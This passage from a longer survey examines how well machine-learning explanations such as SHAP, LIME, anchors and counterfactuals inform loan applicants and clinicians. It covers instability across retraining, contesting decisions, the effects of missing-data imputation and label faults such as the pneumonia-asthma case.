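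Anchors without exceptions and closest counterfactuals are informative even for very complex models because they guarantee the decision for a whole region of inputs. If the nearest approved application is a certain distance from a refused one, the model also refuses every application closer than that. Practical methods seldom give such guarantees. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin allowed anchors to have exceptions in up to 5% of cases, and counterfactual software usually searches for a nearby change without proving that it is the nearest.

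A developer can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing its stability. The guarantee states a radius around the applicant and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within that radius. Günther and colleagues show that gradient explanations with this guarantee are informative as long as the model's slopes have some limit, but that limiting the slopes is not enough without the guarantee.

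The theorems concern what the recipient knows, and an applicant facing a secret model can't rule out very complex ones, even though no real tree has unlimited depth. If the lender disclosed a maximum depth of $K$, SHAP would become informative in principle, but the proof requires a comparison over at least $2^K$ people, which is eight for a depth of three and more than a million for a depth of 20. A model that adds up hundreds of trees is equivalent to a single tree that may be far deeper. The definition of informative also counts any reduction in complexity, however slight, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say how much information is enough in practice.

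The negative results assume that features vary continuously, so that two people almost never share an exact value. Loan data often violate this assumption, since thousands of applicants may have no late payments. Günther and colleagues say that many of their results hold under weaker assumptions, but the argument about SHAP, as given, depends on shared values being rare. The theorems also make assumptions that favor explanation methods, namely that the provider is honest and that the software calculates everything exactly.

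A more basic objection is that an applicant wants to understand one decision, not reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that nobody can formally judge an explanation method by treating each explanation in isolation, and that the methods work by examining how the model treats other cases. This is a good reason for regulators not to rely on such explanations to learn how a lender treats people in general, but it is weaker in an individual dispute. If the model is complex, "You would have been approved with no late payments" is not informative under the definition, because it gives the decision for only one record. That record is the woman's true one, however, so she can see that the error caused her rejection without knowing anything else about the model.

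Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for classes of model as flexible as neural networks, some feature attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to a change in a feature. The theorems cover methods that meet two conditions. The contributions assigned to the features must add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score, and the contributions for the sum of two models must equal the two models' separate contributions added together. SHAP meets both conditions.

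Suppose a lender's model used only income, the average score was 0.5 and the woman scored 0.12. SHAP would give income a contribution of −0.38 regardless of how the model treated other incomes. A slightly higher income might raise her score under one such model and lower it under another, so she could not tell from the −0.38 whether a pay rise would help. Running the model again with a higher income would show whether it did. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a specific question and testing the model directly. Their result depends on the score being able to rise with income over some ranges and fall over others. If the lender guaranteed that the score never falls as income rises, the woman would know that a pay rise could not lower her score.

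### Reasons that change when the model is retrained

The theorems above assume a fixed model, but lenders retrain their models, and training usually involves chance. For example, a random seed (a number that starts the program's random choices) may determine which records each tree learns from. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines how this randomness affects rankings of features by importance. Analysts often base these rankings on the average size of the SHAP values.

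They define three properties that people might want a ranking to have:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model attributes more to the first.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if one possible model attributes more to income and another attributes more to the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. To be stable, it must keep that order for the second model, which makes it unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues have checked the proof by computer.

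The proof takes a few lines and assumes only that two such models exist. How much the result matters depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking. Correlated features make reversals more likely because they carry much of the same information, so a model can predict well by relying on either. The effect is easiest to see in gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The feature used first accounts for the information that both share, and the other accounts only for what remains. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the two features' importance, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The derivation makes idealised assumptions about how trees use features. At a correlation of 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but in their simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

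A second formula describes how often two features change places:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average gap in importance between the features, $\sigma$ is how much that gap varies from one trained model to another, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\Delta$ is zero, either order is equally likely. If $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, about 16% of models reverse the usual order. Caraker and colleagues tested the formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. It was accurate where $\Delta$ was at least half of $\sigma$. For the remaining pairs, slightly more than half of the total, it predicted a reversal rate of 40%, but the actual rate was 18%. Many pairs that look interchangeable therefore have a more stable order than chance would produce.

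Strong correlation alone does not make a pair of features unstable. In a set of breast cancer records, two measurements of cell nuclei (perimeter and area) with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of 2%. Loan data from LendingClub contained no unstable pairs. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but the pair was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

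Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, with different seeds, and compared the rankings of pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models put the features in the less common order. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others. A dataset counted if it had even one unstable pair, so 68% is not the share of explanations that would change. They argue that the true prevalence is probably higher because 20 models can miss instability, but they give the survey's power to detect instability as 60% in one place and 32% in another.

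A simulation of loan refusals comes closer to what an applicant would experience. US lenders must send people they refuse an adverse action notice giving the principal reasons. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications and trained 25 models. Each application had eight features, five of which were correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on the model. The most common change was between salary and bonus, which would make little difference to most people. The researchers also deliberately included several similar features, so the percentage does not carry over to real lenders.

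Lenders can make their reasons repeatable by removing chance from training. With random sampling turned off, the boosting program gave the same ranking in all 50 runs. But when Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models this way on different random selections of 80% of the records, 45 pairs of features were unstable. The main reason given to an applicant can therefore depend on which past borrowers are in the training data, even if every record is accurate. They also report that instability grows when values are missing and when one outcome is much rarer than the other, as default usually is. This fits the flip-rate formula if these conditions make the gap in importance vary more from model to model.

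A faithful explanation of the lender's current model is still true despite these results. If that model relied mainly on income, then income was the main reason for the refusal, even if a retrained model would have relied on debt. But the applicant cannot infer that income matters more than debt to whether people repay. Caraker and colleagues argue that audits are also unreliable when they use SHAP rankings to detect a proxy for a protected characteristic, because retraining can reverse the result. This is a serious problem for an auditor who trains a substitute for the lender's model, but a smaller one if the auditor can examine the model that made the decisions.

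Their remedy is to train many models with different seeds and average the attributions. Interchangeable features then get roughly equal attributions, and the lender reports them as tied, so the ranking is more stable but no longer complete. In the simulation of loan refusals, averaging made every applicant's main reason stable, and income features were tied for 12.3% of applicants.

Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, but the number needed depends on the features. Keeping the flip rate below 5% takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the gap and $\sigma$ is its variation. That is 11 models if the gap is half its variation. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, the formula gives about 120, and averages of 25 models still had a flip rate of 29.8%. The paper reports no flips for an average of 50 models, but only 50 were trained for this test,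 so there was no second average to compare it with.

Averaging adds only modest computing time for data in tables. Caraker and colleagues estimate that starting with five models and adding more only for doubtful pairs would take about 12 models on average. A more serious problem is that the average no longer describes the model that made the decision. The lender still uses a single model, so the applicant would receive reasons based largely on models that never assessed her. For people who need to understand the deployed model, they suggest giving its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

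### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Models whose explanations differ may also differ in whom they refuse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat such conflicts between decisions as one kind of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. They argue that standard explanations do not provide enough evidence to do so.

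Their argument starts from two standards of correctness. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact the decision-maker cares about. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so approving the woman's loan is normatively correct if she would repay it. "Normative" here refers only to the bank's own aims, whether or not they are morally justified.

Nobody knows in advance who will repay, so the bank has to rely on probabilities. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the person's true features and the true probability of repayment for people with those features:

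$$d(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ P(Y = 1 \mid X = x) > \tau, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here 1 means approval, $Y = 1$ means the person repays, and $\tau$ is the threshold that reflects how much risk the bank accepts. The bank's actual decision uses an estimated probability and the features on file, and either can be wrong. Suppose the woman's score is her probability of repaying and the loan formula is accurate. Her true record gives 0.42, above the threshold of 0.40, so refusing her is epistemically incorrect. If she would later lose her job and default, the refusal would still be normatively correct.

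People often challenge a decision by pointing out that its explanation conflicts with common sense. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Two nearly identical applications should normally receive the same decision, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them. But the counterfactual explanation does not show which one, and the mistake may be the approval.

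In an artificial example adapted from the paper, the true probability of repayment equals a single feature $x$, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The lender's faulty model estimates $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5. An applicant with $x = 0.20$ gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while one with $x = 0.26$ gets 0.52 and is approved. Both should have been refused. The counterfactual correctly reveals a nearby error, the second applicant's approval, but the first applicant's refusal was right. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision like the first applicant's "somewhere contestable".

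LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. For the same German applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, as if asking for more money improved the chance of approval. If the true relationship is the opposite and LIME's simple model fits closely enough, some nearby probability estimate must be wrong, but every nearby decision may still be right. In the artificial example, the model estimates $2 - 2x$ when $x$ is at least 0.5, so its estimates fall as the true probability rises. A perfectly faithful LIME explanation around $x = 0.6$ would reveal this mistake, although the model is right to approve everyone in that neighbourhood.

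Anchors can conflict with people's views about what should decide a case. In the German data, an anchor showed that a second model refused everyone who had a low value for checking-account status and wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months. Someone might believe that applicants with enough savings should be approved even for loans that long. Ten people in the training data met both conditions. If the belief is correct, the model made mistakes among them, but that does not help an applicant whose data is similar but who lacks the savings.

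All three theorems assume that the person's intuition is correct, which it often isn't. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may have almost identical records, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan agreement. The examples are also weak evidence of how often such conflicts occur in practice. The model behind the counterfactual and LIME examples was deliberately overfitted and classified 68% of test cases correctly, while labelling everyone a good risk would have been correct for 70%.

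#### Disagreement between equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender has no reason to trust one model over others that come from the same training process and perform about equally well. If 14 of 20 such models would refuse an applicant and six would approve her, a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The theorem behind this bound assumes that her features are accurate and that the lender's model is a random choice from the same process. The lender could calculate the bound using the models it trained to average attributions, provided it did not select them with her case in mind.

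The 30% measures disagreement among the models, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the six models that approve her are wrong. The disagreement does show that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for the lender to review the case. The argument for reversing the refusal is stronger if most of the other models would approve the applicant.

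#### Errors in the record

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the refusal is epistemically incorrect if the applicant can prove that the lender used false information and if the model would have approved her with the correct information. Their proof assumes that the model makes epistemically correct decisions. No real model does so for everyone, but a lender that rejected this assumption would be questioning the model it uses to refuse people.

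To get this evidence, applicants need to see the data held about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs, such as the woman's record without the late payments. Counterfactual software cannot choose this test for her because it has no information about which entries are false.

#### Evidence the model did not consider

A student accused of using AI to cheat might have drafts and a version history that show how she wrote the essay. The detection model did not use them as inputs, so its decision can be correct given the inputs it had but wrong once someone considers that evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using additional features never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, if the probabilities are exact both with and without the new features.

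If errors are simply counted, this holds in general only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability above 0.9, and 100 applicants each have a probability of 0.92. If it approves them all, it should expect eight defaults. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 each have a probability of 0.84. The lender now refuses the second group, 42 of whom would have repaid, so its errors rise from eight to 42. However, it avoids all eight defaults, which is the purpose of a high threshold. The theorem holds for other thresholds if each type of error is weighted by the cost that the threshold implies.

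In practice, lenders rarely have a model that can process whatever evidence an applicant submits. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the lender and applicant to negotiate, and the applicant would have to explain why the evidence changes her probability of repaying. They think lenders should be especially willing to consider new evidence when the model predicts poorly or the case is uncertain.

Freiesleben and colleagues' framework does not cover objections to the lender's standards. If past discrimination made it harder for some groups to repay, a model could estimate their probability of repaying perfectly, and its refusals would count as epistemically correct. The framework also assumes the lender wants to correct its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that lenders and applicants often have opposed interests, and they leave open who should supply the evidence and who should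 mediate.

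## Experiments with missing data

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that applicants who find a false entry in their records can dispute it. But a missing value is harder to notice once software has replaced it with an estimate.

Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai (2019), in *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models*, argued that explanations can only be as good as the data behind them. Their examples came from a hospital system in the American Midwest with records of 76,000 patients. In one, a black-box model predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital, and LIME lists the reasons for the prediction. The patient's two readmissions in the past year come first, followed by a creatinine level of 1.6 and an albumin level of 2.4. But the albumin level and the blood pressure of 90, fifth on the list, were estimates filled in for missing measurements. A doctor who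 checked the patient's chart would find no albumin test and might stop trusting the system.

Ahmad and colleagues imagine an explanation that attributes a patient's low risk of readmission to a low level of troponin, a protein that doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack. If the level were an estimate and the doctor didn't check, the doctor might wrongly assume that a test had ruled out a heart attack. The estimate would also be based on patients with suspected heart trouble, since they are the ones doctors test, and those patients do not represent, for example, a 20-year-old with appendicitis. Troponin would be missing at random only if the dataset contained all the signs of heart trouble that led doctors to order the test.

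Ahmad and colleagues also compared four models of length of stay. The model that used only variables without missing values had an average error of 4.09 days. Filling the gaps with MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations, which predicts each incomplete variable from the others in turn) gave an average error of 2.08 days, and filling them with averages gave 2.40 days. The fourth model used only whether each value was present or missing, and its average error was 2.46 days.

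Leaving out the variables with gaps nearly doubled the prediction error, so those variables contained useful information, but these figures don't measure whether any model's explanations were accurate. Standard multiple imputation, including the usual form of MICE, assumes that data are missing at random. Ahmad and colleagues nevertheless describe MICE as a common choice for data missing not at random. When it is used on such data, the estimates can be systematically wrong even if the model predicts well.

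### How an average hides a feature

In a linear model with independent features, a missing value filled with the feature's average always gets a SHAP value of zero, as the woman's missing income did earlier. The SHAP value is the slope times the value's distance from the average, so it is zero however steep the slope. Vo and colleagues, in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, prove this for a linear regression with one feature.

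Suppose the lender has the woman's income of 24 but no record of how many times she has paid late. It fills in the average, which is one, so her score is 0.5 − 0.18 − 0 = 0.32 and the lender refuses the loan. SHAP attributes −0.18 to income and zero to late payments, so the lender's letter names only her income. If the lender had known that she has never paid late, her score would have been 0.42 and it would have approved her.

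When the lender had three false late payments on file, she could at least find an entry to dispute in the explanation. This time, the explanation does not list the entry that led to her being denied the loan.

Filling gaps with averages also distorts rankings that order features by the average size of their SHAP values across many people, because each filled gap adds a zero. If 40% of applicants had no payment record and the gaps were random, the measured importance of late payments would fall by about 40%, even though the lender's formula had not changed.

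Gaps in the training data can also change the formula. A feature's slope is its covariance with the outcome divided by its variance. Vo and colleagues suggest that filling gaps with averages can make a feature look more important because it reduces the variance. With a single feature, however, it reduces the covariance in the same proportion, so the slope is exactly what the complete records alone would give. Random gaps make the slope less precise but do not bias it.

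Correlated features are a different matter. Suppose the outcome equals $x_1$, while $x_2$ has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With complete data, a linear regression gives them weights of 1 and 0. If half the values of $x_1$ disappear at random and the analyst enters the average, half of its variance and half of its covariances remain, and the weights $a$ and $b$ must satisfy

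$$0.5a + 0.4b = 0.5, \qquad 0.4a + b = 0.8$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.53$ and $b \approx 0.59$. The regression now uses $x_2$ to compensate for missing values of $x_1$, which is sensible for prediction. SHAP values would correctly reflect these weights, but anyone who took them as evidence of what causes the outcome would conclude that the irrelevant feature, $x_2$, mattered slightly more than the real cause, $x_1$.

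### Explanations before and after deletion

Researchers can measure such distortions by deleting some values from a complete dataset and comparing the explanations before and after. Vo and colleagues did this with several public datasets, including one on house values in California and one on diabetes. They deleted between 20% and 80% of the values at random, filled the gaps using six methods and trained a linear regression on each filled-in dataset. They also trained XGBoost, a gradient boosting program that accepts missing values, on the incomplete data. For each model, they calculated a SHAP error, the average squared difference between its SHAP values and those of a linear regression trained on the complete data.

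The table shows which approach predicted best in each setting. MissForest fills in missing values using the predictions of many decision trees, DIMV using a multivariate normal distribution, and Soft-Impute using a few patterns that run through the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Values deleted | Best predictor | Its SHAP error | Lowest SHAP error | SHAP error of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 20% | MissForest | 0.061 | 0.054 (DIMV) | 0.354 |
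| California | 40% | XGBoost | 0.345 | 0.067 (DIMV) | 0.345 |
| California | 60% | XGBoost | 0.362 | 0.076 (DIMV) | 0.362 |
| California | 80% | XGBoost | 0.346 | 0.073 (DIMV) | 0.346 |
| Diabetes | 20% | DIMV | 0.016 | 0.016 (DIMV and two others) | 0.063 |
| Diabetes | 40% | DIMV | 0.027 | 0.027 (DIMV) | 0.125 |
| Diabetes | 60% | Soft-Impute | 0.037 | 0.035 (DIMV) | 0.142 |
| Diabetes | 80% | Averages | 0.049 | 0.048 (Soft-Impute) | 0.224 |

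Vo and colleagues conclude that good predictions do not guarantee good explanations. In three of the eight settings, the method that predicted best, XGBoost, also had the worst SHAP error. Among the six imputation methods, the best predictor never had the worst SHAP error, and on the diabetes data its error was the lowest or nearly the lowest.

The comparison also puts XGBoost at a disadvantage. Boosted trees and a linear regression would produce different SHAP values even without missing values, and Vo and colleagues give no results for XGBoost on complete data. On the California data, its SHAP error was about the same with 20% of values deleted as with 80%, so most of the difference there probably comes from the type of model. On the diabetes data, the error more than tripled over the same range, so the missing values probably mattered. The comparison is harder to interpret because Vo and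 colleagues describe the regression model as a linear regression in one passage and as XGBoost in another.

Missing values did change the order of the most important features. In the regression on complete California data, latitude ranked first, longitude second and the area's median income third. With only 20% of the values deleted, median income ranked first in every other model, including the six that used imputed data. Latitude and longitude are strongly correlated in California, so the regressions may have shifted weight between features, as in the calculation above.

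XGBoost's predictions sometimes depended heavily on whether a value was missing. With 40% of the values deleted, a missing median income added as much as 1.6 to a prediction, and a missing latitude or longitude subtracted as much as 1.2. Ahmad and colleagues explain that XGBoost learns a default branch at each split in a tree for records with missing values. Vo and colleagues had deleted the values at random, so a gap by itself carried no information about house prices. An explanation that cited the missing income could therefore describe the model correctly but be useless as a reason for the price.

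A more accurate estimate of a missing value doesn't always lead to a better explanation. On a dataset of glass samples with 40% of the values deleted, MICE was the least accurate of the six methods at estimating the missing values, with a squared error of 1.617, compared with 0.782 for filling in averages. But its SHAP error was 0.063, compared with 0.080 for filling in averages.

Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers*, offer a reason for results like this. They argue that imputation should reproduce the distribution of the data, and that guessing each value as closely as possible does not achieve this. Suppose half of all applicants earn 20 and the other half earn 40. Entering 30 for everyone gives an average squared error of 100, while picking 20 or 40 at random gives 200. The average has the lower error, but it is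 an income that no applicant has. On one of their simulated datasets, filling in averages usually gave the lowest errors for individual values and MICE gave the highest, but with a quarter of the training values missing, MICE came closest to the original distribution.

To see whether this affected explanations, Shadbahr and colleagues simulated a dataset with 25 features, designed so that each feature's SHAP values should be symmetric. For three types of classifier, they compared a model trained on data imputed with MICE with another accurate model trained on poorly imputed data. The SHAP values were more symmetric with MICE for 21 of the 25 features in a random forest, and for 19 in NGBoost and 15 in XGBoost, which are both boosting programs. The XGBoost result is weak evidence, since 25 coin tosses would produce 15 or more heads about one time in five. Symmetry is also only an indirect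 test, because symmetric SHAP values can still be wrong.

In the same experiments, the choice of imputation method had little effect on how well the classifiers performed on real clinical data. A developer who compared methods only by accuracy would therefore have had little reason to avoid the poor imputation methods.

The effect of imputation on explanations varies between tasks, even within one hospital dataset. In *Mission imputable*, the same blood measurements, such as leukocytes and platelets, remained the most important for diagnosing COVID-19 after imputation. The ranking shifted for predicting whether a patient would deteriorate, although the main markers of inflammation stayed important. The two tasks also used different types of model, so the difference may not come from the tasks alone.

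Vo and colleagues deleted values only at random, as did Shadbahr and colleagues in their SHAP test. Random deletion produces the easiest kind of missingness to handle. In *The Impact of Missing Data Imputation on Model Performance and Explainability*, Baysal Erez, Flokstra and colleagues (2024) also made the chance of deletion depend on the missing values themselves. In that condition, filling the gaps with averages changed the SHAP values of a random forest more than any other method they tried. On a dataset of iris flowers, most methods did worse than under random deletion. However, the three datasets had only 73, 106 and 150 records, so the methods may rank differently on larger ones.

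### Bias and variance

Most of these studies measure how far explanations move when values are missing. An analyst with real data also needs to know how much to trust a particular explanation, and cannot compare it with one from complete data. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, therefore treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and split its expected squared error into two parts:

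$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{\Psi} - \Psi)^2\bigr] = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

$\Psi$ is the explanation that the true relationship between features and outcome would give, and $\hat{\Psi}$ is the explanation of a trained model. The average is over all models that the same training procedure could produce from different samples. Bias is the distance between their average explanation and the true one, and variance is how much individual explanations differ from their average. The measure shows how well explanations match the true relationship, not how well they describe the model.

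Filling in each missing value only once understates the variance, because later calculations use the estimates as if they were observed values. Golchian and Wright tested how much this affects confidence intervals. An interval's coverage is the proportion of repetitions in which it contains the correct value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

They generated 1,000 records at a time from two known formulas, one linear and one not, with correlated features. They then deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values in the affected features, under each of the three kinds of missingness. They filled the gaps once, with averages or MissForest, or between 10 and 40 times, with two versions of MICE. From each completed dataset they drew repeated samples, trained a linear model or XGBoost on each sample and calculated three kinds of explanation:

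- the average size of each feature's SHAP values
- permutation importance, which is how much the model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one feature's values
- partial dependence, which is the average prediction at each value of a feature

The whole procedure was repeated 1,000 times. An interval counted as correct if it contained the average explanation from 10,000 runs on complete data. This tests whether the intervals account for the missing values, but not whether a model trained on complete data would recover the true importance of the features.

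For XGBoost with 40% of the values missing at random, coverage was particularly poor for SHAP and permutation importance when averages replaced the missing values. Coverage with MissForest was better but still well below 95%. With MICE it was usually close to 95%, and sometimes closer than with complete data. Golchian and Wright attribute this partly to chance, because MICE overestimates the variance and repeated sampling underestimates it. These errors happened to cancel here but may not in other settings. Coverage could also be worse when data were missing not at random, and in some tests with linear models it was considerably worse for every method.

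The methods also differed in bias. Averages made important features look less important, especially with the linear formula, while MissForest made them look more important. Golchian and Wright suspect that MissForest overfits because it uses the outcome to fill the gaps. If a lender estimated a past borrower's missing income partly from whether she repaid, the estimate could exaggerate the link between income and repayment. The two versions of MICE had much less bias, even though multiple imputation also needs the outcome to give valid results.

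Golchian and Wright repeated the comparison on 1,599 Portuguese red wines, using XGBoost to predict a quality rating from chemical measurements. They deleted 40% of the values at random. The squared prediction error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 when they filled the gaps with MICE and 0.48 when they used averages. Alcohol was among the most important features, but using averages drastically reduced its apparent importance. It also made the confidence intervals narrower than those from complete data, so an analyst would have been more confident in a less accurate result. The order of the features changed little, though, and the rise of about a sixth in prediction error gave some warning.

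In these experiments, imputation affected both the model's training and its explanations. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect on explanations by keeping the model fixed and correct. It studied a version of Shapley values that divides a model's predictive accuracy among its features, so the results describe a population and not one person. In the simulation, one site had 300 complete records, and three others each had 2,000 records but lacked two of the ten features. The table shows the squared errors of the importance scores for a linear model.

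| Data used | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 complete records only | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| All sites, gaps filled with averages | 0.111 | 0.008 | 0.118 |
| All sites, gaps filled with MICE | 0.112 | 0.008 | 0.120 |
| All sites, with the true values restored | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.032 |

Adding the other sites reduced the variance to less than a tenth, but about 94% of the remaining error was bias, which more records of the same kind would not remove. Some of this bias came from the sites' somewhat different populations rather than from imputation, and it remained even when the true values were restored. The harm also depends on whether the reader needs the scores themselves or only the order of the features. For the linear model, the scores from imputed data put the features in almost exactly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.99), but the correlation fell to 0.86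 for a model with more complicated curves.

Li and colleagues got similar results with averages and MICE, and infer that switching between standard methods does not solve the problem. But the features in their simulation were uncorrelated, so the other features gave MICE no information about a missing one. Golchian and Wright used correlated features and found a clear advantage for MICE. Li and colleagues left MICE out of their tests on air pollution and Alzheimer's data, where features are likely to be correlated, so those tests cannot show whether switching to MICE would help.

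Their own method, FUSHAP, does not fill in missing values. It calculates the importance scores from the complete records and works out how much each record shifts them. It then learns to predict these shifts from the features that another site records, and compares the average prediction at that site with the average among the complete records. A difference suggests that the complete records are unrepresentative by chance, and FUSHAP uses it to correct the scores. A separate test excludes sites whose data conflict with the complete records.

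FUSHAP reduced the total error in the simulation to 0.052. On pollution data from Beijing, its error was 1.6 to 2.6 times lower than the best imputation method's. But it performed badly in the simulations with only 100 complete records. An auditor could use it to study which features matter across several banks, but it cannot explain why a bank refused a particular applicant.

### Remedies for missing values

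The simplest remedy is to tell people which values are estimates. Ahmad and colleagues mark them in their hospital example and regard a disclaimer as the minimum for any explanation of an individual case, but they warn that people may rely too heavily on automated advice despite one. Marking estimates among the reasons in the lender's letter would not have helped the woman, because her late payments contributed zero, so the letter did not list them. The lender would have to list every estimated entry, whatever its contribution.

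The lender could also rerun the model with other plausible numbers of late payments. The woman would score 0.42 with none and 0.12 with three, so the decision depends on something the lender doesn't know. This test requires no assumption about why the value is missing. It also gives the lender a reason to ask for her payment history before deciding, just as a doctor could order the troponin test.

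A missingness indicator is an extra feature that records whether a value is present, so the model can use that information and an explanation can show it. When Ahmad and colleagues used indicators in place of the values, the average error was 2.46 days, compared with 2.08 days with MICE. They think this may be good enough for practical use. Explanations based on the indicators would at least reflect a doctor's actual decision to order a test or not.

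If past borrowers without a payment record defaulted more often, a model with a missing-data indicator would learn to lower the woman's score for a gap that the lender may have caused. "We have no record of your payments" would still be a more useful reason than her income, since she could supply the record. A model that learns from gaps also depends on their causes staying the same. Ahmad and colleagues make this point about XGBoost's default branches, and it also applies to an indicator for a missing test if a hospital starts ordering that test for everyone.

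Cinquini, Giannotti and colleagues extended LIME, an explanation method, to records with missing values. This can help when the model accepts missing values, because the explanation no longer depends on a filled-in value, but the model may still handle missing values unreasonably.

Multiple imputation has the best experimental support for describing how features relate to an outcome, but it can be as unhelpful as an average if the lender reports only the pooled result. Suppose it gives the woman 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 late payments in five versions of her record. The contributions are +0.10, +0.10, 0, 0 and −0.20, and their average is zero. The variation between them contains the useful information. With a fixed formula, the usual pooling rule for $m$ versions with a variance of $B$ between them gives a standard error of

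$$\sqrt{\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{m}\right)B} = \sqrt{1.2 \times 0.015} \approx 0.13$$

That is larger than the 0.08 by which she missed the threshold, and the lender would have approved her in two of the five versions.

The method also requires training many more models. For the wine data, Golchian and Wright's procedure used 40 imputations and 15 rounds of training for each, or 600 models. An average over those models would not describe the one that made a particular decision. Caraker and colleagues face the same problem when they average attributions to make them stable. Digitale, writing about hospital records, adds that a method has to work in real time as well as during development. A lender assessing a new applicant, for instance, cannot use the outcome to fill in her missing data, because she has not yet repaid or defaulted.

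Interpretable models can reveal problems that imputation creates. Baysal Erez and colleagues tested the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. On their two datasets with few features, it was about as accurate as a random forest at every level of missingness, but it was usually less accurate on the lung dataset, which had 325 features and 73 records. They also describe earlier research that used such curves to judge whether values in medical data were missing completely at random. If a lender filled gaps with the average and people with gaps defaulted more often, the curve could dip sharply at exactly that average. A reader could then see that the gaps were not completely random, but not whether they depended on the missing values themselves.

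But the lender's formula was interpretable from the start, so the woman could have used it to check her score of 0.32. She would still have needed someone to tell her that the single late payment was an estimate.

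## Wrong labels, biased samples and unsuitable reference data

A model can learn misleading patterns from a dataset even when nothing in it is missing. For example, medical records may be accurate but reflect how doctors treated their patients, or a lender may have recorded some repaid loans as defaults. An explanation can expose such a fault if its reason looks odd to someone who knows the subject. But if the reason looks sensible, even a completely faithful explanation can hide the fault.

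### Treatment effects in medical records

The pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death came from a project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients might die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project's most accurate models, neural networks, were never used on patients. On one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

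The researchers noticed the asthma pattern in a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the project, the doctors they asked thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, caused by the extra care asthmatic patients received. The researchers were sure the neural networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to correct for asthma but did not know what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma.

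Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate interpretable model on the same kind of records, from 14,199 patients. Like the explainable boosting machine, it adds up curves for single features and terms for a few pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. It learned the asthma pattern again and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, two patterns the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not yet investigated this.

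The heart rate curve revealed a fault in how hospitals recorded the data. It showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

A doctor can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But the records cannot show how much asthma should raise the risk, because few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not fully remove the pattern, since the model could learn part of it from correlated features such as wheezing.

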